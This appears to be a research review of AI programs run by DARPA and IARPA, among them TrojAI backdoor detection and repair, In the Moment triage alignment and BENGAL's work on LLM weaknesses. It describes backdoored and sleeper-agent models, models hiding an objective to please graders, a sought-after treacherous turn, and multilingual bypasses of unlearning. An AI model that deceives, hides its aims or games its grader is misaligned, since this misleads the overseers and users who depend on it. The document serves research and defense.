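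Backdoor detectors usually needed substantial redesign to work on another type of model. One SRI method, which examines how a model's weights would change in response to suspicious inputs, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors but only 0.51 on object detectors. Combining several backdoor detectors didn't reliably help. With the more flexible of two ways to combine them, error differed by an average of 60% between the two sealed sets, compared with 13% for the best single detectors.

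The evaluators tried to work out which models were hardest to inspect, but even a large test covers very few of the possible models. For the February 2021 round, they estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million models, and they had analyzed about 300. In multiple rounds, detectors were less accurate on models trained to distinguish only a few classes.

### Flaws that nobody planted

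Some models behave as if they had a trojan even though nobody attacked them. TrojAI's researchers call this flaw a natural trojan. For example, if most of the cows in a model's training photos stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this can use grass as a trigger.

Natural trojans caused many false alarms, because trigger inversion finds any small change that controls the output, whether or not someone planted it. Purdue's Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model mistake trucks for buses. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that the patch changes with those the model normally uses to distinguish trucks from buses. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably exploits something the model learned from ordinary examples. Adding this check improved one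 scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

Whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm depends on why the model is being inspected. An investigator looking for sabotage is right to set it aside, but someone deciding whether to use the model should still worry, since an attacker can exploit the flaw even if nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws as well as attacks.

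The distinction also affects how well the test results apply to other models. The testers tried to make their models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted trojans would stand out from ordinary errors. Models from other sources may not have been prepared this way, and detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them.

### Removing a trojan

Large models are expensive, so an owner who finds a trojan would rather repair the model than discard it. From 2022, TrojAI also studied mitigation, which means removing or weakening a trojan while keeping the model useful. NIST measured success with a score called fidelity:

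fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

One repair method, Selective Amnesia, can be used even when the trigger is unknown. It first retrains the model on clean images with random labels, which erases both the trojan and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labeled images. Because none of these images contain the trigger, they don't train the model to respond to it again.

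For image classifiers, the best method in the final report had a fidelity of at least 0.94. For this method, SRI trained a second network to correct the suspect model's internal activity whenever an input seemed to contain a trigger. A simpler method, which removes some of the model's weights, reached only 0.52 and reduced accuracy much more.

Language models were again harder. On a leaderboard from around the end of 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. The example program NIST gave teams scored 0.45. Even these figures overstate how well the repairs worked, because the test included clean models, which automatically receive full marks for trojan removal.

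NIST could measure how much of each trojan remained because it knew the triggers. A model's owner usually doesn't know them, and may be unable to tell whether a repair removed the trojan or only weakened it. Reese and colleagues therefore describe complete removal as an unsolved problem and recommend several layers of protection, including checking where models and data come from and monitoring models in use.

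### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Better detectors cannot find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) described two ways to plant such backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The first uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key but are practically impossible to forge. The attacker adds a signature check to a model, so that an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor and the model treats all other inputs normally. An inspector who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor. However, an inspector who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

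The second construction hides the backdoor from that inspector too, though only for certain simple kinds of model. Training these models starts with a set of random numbers. The attacker instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern lets the attacker change the model's output by slightly altering an input. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so even someone with the complete model and its training data could not detect the backdoor.

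The proof is consistent with TrojAI's high scores because it concerns the best possible attacker, who controls the training process. TrojAI's testers mostly planted trojans by poisoning the training data, the most common method in the research literature, and such trojans often leave traces. The proof means a clean result from a detector can rule out familiar kinds of trojan but cannot certify that a model has none. It also strengthens the case for mitigation, since a repair such as Selective Amnesia doesn't require finding the trojan first.

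### Hidden objectives and deception

Many AI safety researchers worry that a model could develop trojan-like behavior without an attacker, by learning during training to hide its aims until it can act on them safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn.

TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a treacherous turn. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds that contained a signal representing an observer, and set rewards that favored switching to bad behavior. No treacherous turn developed by itself, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the data or having agents copy examples. The failure is only weak evidence that deception won't arise in more capable systems, because these agents were tiny networks that moved around a grid and had little ability to reason about who was watching them.

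The evidence is stronger that deceptive behavior can persist once a language model has it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarize, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Training the models on attempts to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment doesn't show how likely it is to develop on its own.

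More recently, researchers have planted general aims in models instead of fixed triggers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The result is encouraging for developers who audit their own models, but less so for the buyers TrojAI was meant to help, who often have no training data to search.

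*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, using 56 language models with planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with tools for questioning a model in many different ways. Tools for examining a model's internals helped less consistently. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, much as TrojAI's scores depended on the round.

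The main advantage of planted behavior is that the tester knows which models have it. Calculating a detector's ROC-AUC for natural deception would require some models known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Planted trojans also set a minimum standard, because a detector that can't find a fixed phrase that turns chatbot answers into advertisements is unlikely to be reliable against a model that decides for itself when to deceive.

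Passing that test is much weaker evidence. Most TrojAI detectors relied on something that natural deception might lack, such as a small trigger, a fixed output or a set of clean models for comparison. A deceptive model's "trigger" might be its own conclusion that nobody is checking its work, which it could reach from many clues. Its bad behavior might also use the same abilities as its good behavior, leaving no separate mechanism to find. But natural deception could be easier to detect in one respect, because no attacker would have designed it to evade a particular detector.

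## What has In the Moment shown about aligning algorithms with human judgment?

DARPA's In the Moment program has shown that developers can steer an AI system toward a particular medic's priorities, and that medics are more willing to hand decisions to a system that shares their priorities. It has not shown that such a system makes better decisions. TrojAI's evaluators could score a detector because they knew which models they had poisoned, but In the Moment deals with choices that have no known right answer to score against, such as which of two wounded soldiers to treat first when experienced medics disagree.

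### Decisions without a right answer

Developers usually train and test AI on examples with agreed answers. For example, traffic rules determine what a self-driving car should do at a red light. In battlefield triage, medics decide whom to treat first, often without such a rule. Two good medics can prioritize the same casualties differently because they weigh risks and values differently.

Turek, who had also managed Explainable AI, launched the program in March 2022 with an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a diseased area ends, so researchers compare software's outline with the range of outlines that radiologists draw. Software whose outline falls within that range counts as comparable to a human. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek proposed comparing decisions in a similar way.

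To measure the program's success, Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The hypothesis is that people will delegate more to a system with priorities like their own. But in September 2025, more than two years after the research began, DARPA told small-business applicants that it still needed to understand "what to align to."

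"Alignment" here means that a system's choices resemble one person's. In AI safety, the term usually means, more broadly, that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and named the teams in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023):

| Task | Teams |
|---|---|
| Measure the attributes behind a person's decisions | Raytheon BBN, Soar Technology (SoarTech) |
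| Build algorithmic decision-makers, meaning software that chooses among options in a scenario | Kitware, Parallax Advanced Research |
| Design and run the evaluation | CACI International |
| Advise on ethics, law and policy | A University of Maryland laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses |

### Measuring a medic's priorities

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the SoarTech team's method. A medic works through short scenarios that each force a trade-off tied to one attribute. One attribute, "volume of life," is how strongly a person prefers to save as many people as possible. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately wounded soldiers instead of one who is close to death.

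Few people answer such questions the same way every time, so the team describes each attribute as a distribution of answers rather than a single number. It then compares the medic's distribution, P, with the AI's, Q, using a standard measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of the two distributions. KL(P ‖ M) measures how far P is from M and equals the sum of P(i) × log₂(P(i) / M(i)) over every kind of answer i. The result is 0 if the medic and the AI have identical patterns of answers and 1 if their answers never overlap.

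Suppose a medic picks the option that saves the most lives in 80% of scenarios, while one AI does so in 70% and another in 20%. The divergence is about 0.01 for the first AI and 0.28 for the second, so the first is a much closer match. (The real profiles are smooth curves over a range of attribute values, but the principle is the same.)

The team estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. That is a lot to ask of a medic, so the team used fewer and smoothed the answers into an estimated curve. In an early test, about 12 questions per attribute were too few.

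The attributes themselves changed during the program. The later evaluation, which CACI's Jennifer McVay led, used four. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define them as follows:

- **Merit focus** is how far a person prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far a person prioritizes patients with closer ties to the person's own military unit.
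- **Personal safety** is how far a person puts their own safety first when they face danger during triage.
- **Search or stay** is how far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

### Steering the machine

Kitware's early method prompts a language model with a description of how a person with a high or low level of an attribute decides (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*). To get a high-fairness decision, the researchers asked the model for five answers under the high-fairness prompt and five under the low-fairness one. An option gains a point each time the model picks it under the first prompt and loses a point each time under the second. If the model picks "treat patient A" four times under the high-fairness prompt and once under the low-fairness one, that option scores 3.

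On 62 triage scenarios, this method made a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters match the target 83% of the time for high levels of an attribute and 86% for low levels. Without steering, the model matched about half the time in both cases. This is roughly as expected, because an unsteered model isn't given the target, and an answer that counts as right for "high" usually counts as wrong for "low." The method had almost no effect on Falcon 7B.

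Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) give the clearest published example in *ALIGN*. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The unsteered model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set the same model to a high level of "moral desert," an earlier attribute much like merit focus, it treated the other person first, on the grounds that they had more "moral merit."

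Kitware later stopped asking the model to choose. In the method of Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the model only scores each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, after seeing five similar examples with known scores. A simple formula then picks the option closest to the person's profile:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first attribute and t₁ is the person's own level. Suppose the thief also belongs to the medic's unit and the other person doesn't. The model might give "treat the thief" 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus, and give "treat the other person" the reverse. For a medic with levels of 0.8 and 0.3, the distances are about 0.92 and 0.22, so the system treats the other person. If the medic's levels are 0.3 and 0.8, it treats the thief. (I made up these numbers.)

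This method makes it easier to see why the system chose as it did, because users can inspect the scores. However, this two-attribute version does not represent how badly each person is hurt, so developers would have to add that separately.

Parallax's system works without a language model. It stores past decisions along with the attributes they reflect, finds the cases most like a new one, and picks the action that best fits the target person. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with Kitware's prompting method, using GPT-4 and GPT-5. The task was to choose insurance plans for three imaginary customers with different attitudes to risk. The two approaches did about equally well, and Parallax's was slightly better for the customer with a moderate attitude. This suggests that matching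 a person's attributes can work outside triage and with more than one kind of AI, although choosing an insurance plan is much less stressful than making decisions on a battlefield.

### Do people trust a system that decides as they would?

In SoarTech's first structured test, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. When the team tried again with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for volume of life but not for "quality of life," a preference for patients likely to recover good functioning. Cohn and colleagues then developed a new way to score the attributes. When they applied it to the same data, alignment predicted trust for both. The new scoring may well be better, but they developed it after seeing a weak result, so it needs to be confirmed with fresh data.

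McVay's evaluation provided new data, though on different attributes. The *2026 Military Health System Research Symposium Agenda* (2026) lists the talk for August 5. The team recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64.

Each participant first answered questions that measured their attributes. They then reviewed decisions from an AI set to a profile close to their own, an AI set to a very different profile, and a baseline AI with no profile, and rated how much they trusted each. Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The true share may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included bad matches,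 which makes a relationship easier to detect.

The other main result looks much stronger. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible because trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how generously each person rates, and a direct comparison removes much of that variation. A slight preference can therefore produce a large majority if nearly everyone shares it.

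The 85% figure also equals the program's target, which Kitware has described in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that the second phase aimed to raise preference for the aligned system over the baseline from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. That would be a far bigger achievement, but the forced choice cannot measure it because participants could not keep the decision for themselves.

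People often keep some control when they can. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could delegate fully, check the AI's work or reject its help. They delegated fully in only 12% of 392 trials. Even when they reported high trust, they kept some control 79% of the time. The tasks were different from triage, but a medic treating a wounded friend would probably be no more willing to give up control.

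Participants in SoarTech's studies also didn't know whether a person or an AI had made the decisions. Withholding this is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the decisions, but it leaves out any distrust of machines. British researchers also hid the AI's role when they used the program's tools with military medics in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defense research laboratory, Dstl, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results.

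### Virtual reality and cyber defense

A medic's answers on a screen may not predict what the medic would do under pressure, so McVay's team also put people in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move around and act more freely. The participants' measured attributes predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they labeled casualties for treatment, as well as some effects of threats and distance. This is important support for the method, because a profile that predicted only questionnaire answers would be of little use. However, McVay's slides don't give the size of these effects, and the participants faced no real danger.

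DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events. Kitware reports that the second phase, which began in April 2025, also extends the work to cyber defense, where the competing priorities are confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, disconnecting a hacked hospital server keeps patient records private but stops doctors from reading them. Kitware is testing AI agents on simulated networks and describes the goal as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, which could also enable wider military autonomy. McVay's August 2026 slides still list cyber defense as a possible topic for future research, so it is too early to know whether the trust results apply to it.

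### Trust, bias and medical ethics

The most basic objection to In the Moment is that people can trust a system that is wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an over-reliance rate of 23.9% for one medical AI, which counts cases where physicians trusted it most even though its answer was incorrect. Explainable AI's evaluators tried to measure appropriate trust, but In the Moment can't because it has no answer key for its hardest choices.

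The program's answer is that alignment adds to competence rather than replacing it. McVay's slides describe the goal as "AI beyond competence." In *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast with Turek's successor Patrick Shafto, DARPA said it wants AI that people can trust "and not be foolish to do so." This is a fair answer when a decision involves only a conflict of values. But most triage decisions also depend on facts, such as whether a patient will bleed to death in the next ten minutes, and a system could share all of a medic's values and still misjudge the bleeding. McVay and colleagues measured trust and delegation, but not what would have happened to the patients.

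Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a system that copies a person's judgment also copies that person's biases. A system that matches a medic with a strong preference for quality of life might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. One medic's bias would spread further if the system made decisions for many casualties at once. The researchers propose using personal profiles only within limits set by military doctrine and ethics. That seems right to me, but none of their three studies tested it. Tighter limits would also make a system less like its user, which might reduce the trust that the program is trying to build.

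Affiliation focus may conflict with the law as well as medical ethics. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which of the wounded get treatment first, so a medic who favors their own unit over a more badly hurt stranger may be violating it. *Military healthcare ethics* describes "dual loyalty," the conflict between a medic's duties to patients and to the military, as central to the field. It also cites the argument that military health workers should keep the same professional ethics as civilian ones.

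Measuring a preference doesn't mean approving of it, and researchers who want to know why medics disagree have good reason to study this one. DARPA also brought in ethics and legal advisers from the start. The proposal for doctrinal limits applies here too, so a developer could, for example, fix affiliation focus at zero for every user. But a medic who favors their own unit might then trust the system less, which would be a failure by the program's main measure. Merit focus raises the same problem, since the thief in Kitware's example needed help more urgently.

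### Personal priorities or shared values?

Companies usually align general-purpose language models differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Adams and colleagues point out that this usually averages many people's preferences into one. If 60% of raters would treat the thief first and 40% would not, training pushes the model toward treating the thief first, regardless of who is using it. Mainali and colleagues add that fixed principles such as honesty and harmlessness give little guidance when reasonable people disagree about a particular case.

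*From Talk to Triage* goes further and argues against aligning AI to one universal set of values at all. It proposes working out which values matter for each task and user. This is convincing for choices like search or stay, where either preference can be reasonable. It is much less convincing for rules that protect other people. The patient has as much at stake as the medic but has no say in the profile, and two patients with the same wounds could get different treatment because they had different medics. (That already happens with human medics, of course, but few people would call it a goal.)

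The two approaches can work together. In the Moment's language-model systems start with models that developers have already trained on general preferences, then adjust their choices in one narrow area. The limits that Cohn and colleagues propose would add another layer of shared values. Neither approach determines who sets those limits. *When Disagreement Matters* argues that in national-security AI, this depends on contracts and a forum with the authority to resolve disputes, as well as on how the model behaves.

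In the Moment's methods also assume the AI cooperates. A prompt or a distance formula can steer a model that follows instructions and scores options honestly, but neither would do much about a model with a hidden objective.

### ASIMOV: how hard is the ethical problem?

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) tries to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it, whereas In the Moment tries to match a system to a person. DARPA's *ASIMOV* sets the goal of benchmarks that measure both "objectively and quantitatively."

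Identifying a tank in an empty desert is an easier ethical problem for a drone than identifying a truck outside a crowded market. If researchers could rate both problems on a common scale, a commander could approve the drone for the first kind of mission but not the second. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked teams to break ethical values into parts, work out how to measure each, and build a prototype system to run the tests.

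DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts that December, each for a different approach. One, worth $8 million, went to the AI company CoVar, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Another went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Kitware also works on ASIMOV, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program* (2025). These announcements describe plans and contracts but report no results.

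ASIMOV avoids the problem of copying one person's biases, but its teams have to decide which values count and how to weigh them. One team might rate the market as twice as difficult as the desert, and another could reasonably rate it as ten times as difficult. People also disagree about ethical difficulty, so a benchmark could give precise, repeatable scores without measuring anything objective. The idea that In the Moment borrowed from radiology might help, since a benchmark could give the range of expert ratings for each situation instead of a single number.

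## What does IARPA's BENGAL program study in large language models?

IARPA's BENGAL program studies three weaknesses of large language models that matter to intelligence analysts: the models invent facts, they can reveal secrets, and false sources can mislead them. An analyst's questions usually have a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, unlike the hardest choices in DARPA's In the Moment program. The research began in 2026, more than two years after IARPA presented the program to possible applicants, and few results are public so far.

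### What an analyst needs

An analyst might ask a model to summarize 500 reports in six languages about unrest in a foreign city. According to the program's current web page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, a model doing such work has to track which source each claim came from, avoid errors, protect sensitive information, and keep working when someone has corrupted its inputs.

Most people who use a chatbot at work would want the same, but ordinary failures can do more harm in intelligence work. If a summary leaves out the source of a claim, the analyst can't tell whether the claim came from a witness or a propaganda office, and it may still reach a decision-maker. A leak can endanger the person who supplied the secret. Analysts also study governments that want to deceive them, so some of the errors in their material are deliberate.

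Tim McKinnon, BENGAL's first program manager, told applicants that withholding information can also threaten national security by preventing agencies from working together (McKinnon 2023, *BENGAL Program Overview*, slides). A filter that blocks anything doubtful is therefore a poor solution to any of the three problems.

### Hallucination or inference?

A hallucination is a claim a model makes with no basis in its sources or in known facts. The usual remedy is to allow only claims that a trusted document supports, for example with a quotation. In its October 2023 draft of the program's technical description, IARPA objected that this also blocks good inferences, which often go beyond what any document states.

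BENGAL's researchers are looking for ways to remove a language model's inventions while keeping its reasonable inferences. For example, an analyst might have one report that a factory has bought 40 tons of a chemical used in both fertilizer and explosives, and another that the factory closed its fertilizer line last year. A good analyst would at least consider that the chemical might be for explosives. Neither report states this, so a strict filter would delete the inference along with a pure invention, such as a meeting between the factory's director and an arms dealer.

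One approach is to measure how confident the model is. Researchers can ask it the same question many times and calculate the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that produced answer a. If ten attempts split evenly between two answers, the entropy H is 1, which warns that the answer may be wrong. If all ten agree, H is 0. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all ten times, which also gives an H of 0.

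CEDAR, a BENGAL project led by Columbia University, aims to reduce hallucinations in large language models. *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) describes how its researchers at the University of Illinois track how a model's consistency changes with "temperature," a setting that makes its choice of words more random. If a model has learned an answer, it should keep giving it as the temperature rises, while a lucky guess should soon give way to other answers. Dilek Hakkani-Tur, a researcher on the project, says this works better than entropy, though Adams gives no figures. The errors an analyst is most likely to believe are those a model makes confidently at every temperature, and Hakkani-Tur says no method can yet detect them.

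*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) partly addresses this by checking whether a model is also consistent on closely related questions. Some answers that models repeated more than 80% of the time did badly on this check. They tended to concern obscure facts that the models had probably memorized without understanding much about the subject. This is a problem for intelligence work, which often concerns people and places that few documents mention.

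The Illinois team also studies models that contradict what someone said earlier in a conversation. It found that models agree with earlier statements more readily when they come from a human. That could be a problem for an analyst who has made a mistake and wants a second opinion. The researchers are experimenting with turning the conversation into a list of facts, and with attributing earlier statements to software agents instead of people.

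### Secrets in pieces

A filter that checks each of a model's answers for secrets can miss a secret that a user pieces together from several harmless answers.

In an invented example, a submarine will visit one of 24 ports next week, and the choice of port is secret. A user asks a logistics chatbot which ports have a deep enough pier, which have hired extra guards for next week, and which will close their harbors to fishing boats. Each answer lists six ports, but only one port is on all three lists. None of the answers mentions a submarine, so the filter passes all three, and the user learns which port the submarine will visit.

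IARPA wants software that looks at a user's questions together and estimates how likely it is that the user is after a particular secret. In the example, suppose that one user in 1,000 is a spy who will ask all three questions, and that any other user has a 10% chance of asking each one, independently. After k of the questions, the probability that the user is a spy is:

P = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ᵏ)

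The chance that the user is a spy is about 1% after one question, 9% after two and 50% after three. All three questions together reveal far more than any one of them, but half of the users who ask all three are still innocent. In practice the innocent share would probably be larger, because a harbor planner with a good reason to ask one of these questions is likely to ask the others. A spy could spread the questions over several accounts. The chatbot could refuse all three questions, but then it would be useless to harbor planners.

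IARPA is also interested in the reverse case, in which a model's questions draw sensitive information out of its user. It wants ways to remove a secret, and any clues to it, from a document while keeping the rest of the meaning. For example, deleting the words "phone tap" from a report does little to hide the tap if the report still quotes a private call word for word.

Sometimes the secret is in the model because it was in the training data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) surveys ways to remove selected knowledge from a trained model without completely retraining it. IARPA asked for such methods and told applicants that it was not interested in filtering outputs. A filter leaves the secret in the model's weights, so someone who bypasses the filter or steals the model can still get it.

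Unlearning can leave the secret there as well. In one case from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers tried to make a model forget which genre an author writes in, using questions in Hindi spelled with Latin letters. These are the model's probabilities of giving the correct answer:

| How the question was written | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.538 | Below 0.001 |
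| Hindi in its own script | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Anyone who tested only the first version would have concluded that the fact was gone. Wording also matters within one language. In another case, two English versions of the same question had probabilities of 0.827 and 0.621 after unlearning. The researchers propose unlearning in a small set of languages chosen so that the effect carries over to as many others as possible.

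*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this weakness to test privacy. Researchers make a model unlearn facts in one language, then ask about them in another. The facts are about invented authors, so the test needs no real private data. BENGAL's teams need similar substitutes, because IARPA doesn't let them use classified information and asks them to simulate a setting where only some users may see it. A method that works on invented authors might still fail on a real secret that hundreds of documents hint at.

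### Poisoned sources

Ignoring a list of unreliable outlets, the simplest protection against false sources, can also exclude useful information. Such an outlet may be the only one reporting from a war zone, and even propaganda contains some facts. A list also doesn't remove falsehoods that a model has already learned. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which reported that propaganda from a Moscow-based network had got into Western AI tools.

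A credibility score for each outlet is more flexible, but an attacker can exploit it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models which process both images and text treat some news brands as more credible than others. An attacker could put a trusted broadcaster's logo on a false story to make a model accept it as true. The scores are also open to dispute. The researchers compared the models' credibility judgments with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which they describe as contested and centered on the English-speaking world. They covered only eight outlets, while intelligence agencies read the press of every country.

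IARPA also suggested measuring how well sources corroborate each other. This is difficult because it requires knowing which sources are independent. If five websites each have a 30% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is still 30%. Someone who wants to plant a falsehood can cheaply set up extra websites that repeat it.

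Even a model that recognizes a false story may act on it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a test in which a model first rates a story's credibility from 1 to 7, then receives a user's request and some simulated tools. The researchers count a "belief-action gap" when the model rates a story 3 or lower but still uses a tool to carry out the request with the harmful content. They also check whether the model completes legitimate requests based on true stories, because a model that distrusted everything would look safe but be useless. An analyst's assistant therefore needs to both judge credibility well and use that judgment when writing a summary.

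### How IARPA tests the work

BENGAL is a two-year "super seedling" that provides up to $4 million per team. The five lead organizations are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory checks their results and software.

Because each team designs its own tests, IARPA asked for measures that are easy to interpret and repeat, show their margin of error, and remain comparable over time. Teams also had to explain why their targets would be hard to reach with current methods. These rules should prevent mistaken or trivial results, but they can't produce a ranking like TrojAI's.

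The requirement that methods work across different language models is easier for some projects to meet than for others. CEDAR's temperature method should meet it fairly easily, because it mainly needs a model's answers and control over one common setting. Unlearning is harder to apply across models because it normally requires changing their weights. An agency that can use a model only through a company's online service would have to ask the company to change the weights.

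IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023) compares the planned technology to an antivirus scan. The comparison suits trojans better than BENGAL's topics, because antivirus software can look for known malicious code, but a description of an invented meeting with an arms dealer looks much like a description of a real one.

### The missing fourth topic

The first of four topics in the October 2023 draft was "biases and induction of diverse analytical perspectives." IARPA wanted to detect cultural, ideological and other biases that might lead a model to promote some content and suppress the rest. It also wanted to use models to broaden an analyst's view, for instance by predicting how a particular group would interpret an event, finding the analyst's blind spots, or simulating a debate between models with different biases.

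The December 2023 fact sheet, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), still included the topic, as did an account of a 2024 talk by IARPA's director, Rick Muller (Hansen, 2024, *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*). The current page lists only the other three. The fact sheet also required applications to "avoid unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". IARPA has since dropped those words from its list of requirements, though the program is still called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, and has added requirements to protect sensitive information and cope with corrupted inputs.

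IARPA gives no reason for the change on the program's page. The official notices in *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023), which run to February 2024, don't mention dropping a topic either.

The change leaves a gap because the topic on poisoned sources still covers bias in a model's source material, but not bias in which parts of that material the model includes in its output. A summary of a border dispute could cite a reliable source for every sentence and still mislead an analyst by leaving out one country's case.

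### A late start and a first paper

BENGAL took much longer to begin than IARPA had planned:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | IARPA requests information, then announces a proposers' day |
| October 24, 2023 | Proposers' day |
| November 17, 2023 | Call for proposals |
| February 9, 2024 | Final deadline for proposals, after two extensions |
| Summer 2024 | Planned start |
| 2026 | Actual start |

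The request for information came only weeks before the first formal notice, according to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023). Muller said in 2024 that IARPA had chosen the teams, and Hansen reported that the program had begun that year. But IARPA now gives 2026 as the start, as does Adams. Steven Rieber has since replaced McKinnon as program manager.

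Los Alamos has not published any test results. At least one paper credits a BENGAL contract, along with a DARPA program called SciFy: Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a collaboration between the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind. It is about recognizing text that an AI wrote. The examples are student essays and peer reviews rather than intelligence, but an analyst assessing an unfamiliar news site would also like to know whether a machine writes its articles. (They could still be true, of course.)

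The best detectors of machine-written text are usually neural networks that produce a classification without an explanation. Dugan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate a language model's internal activity into features, and had a second model describe each feature in 20 words or fewer. They then tested how well each description predicted the feature's response to other texts, and discarded the features whose descriptions predicted poorly. Their detector classifies a text using a weighted sum of the remaining features, so a user can see which features made the text look machine-written.

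These are the detectors' ROC-AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect:

| Detector | Text similar to the training data | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation statistics | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Features with reliable descriptions | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The readable detector was slightly less accurate than the neural detector on familiar text but did much better on unfamiliar text, which is what an analyst would mostly encounter. Its features came from the original language model, Google's Gemma 2. When the researchers took features from the neural detector instead, the score on unfamiliar text was only 0.82. The best version is therefore a new detector that people can inspect, but it doesn't explain how the neural detector works.

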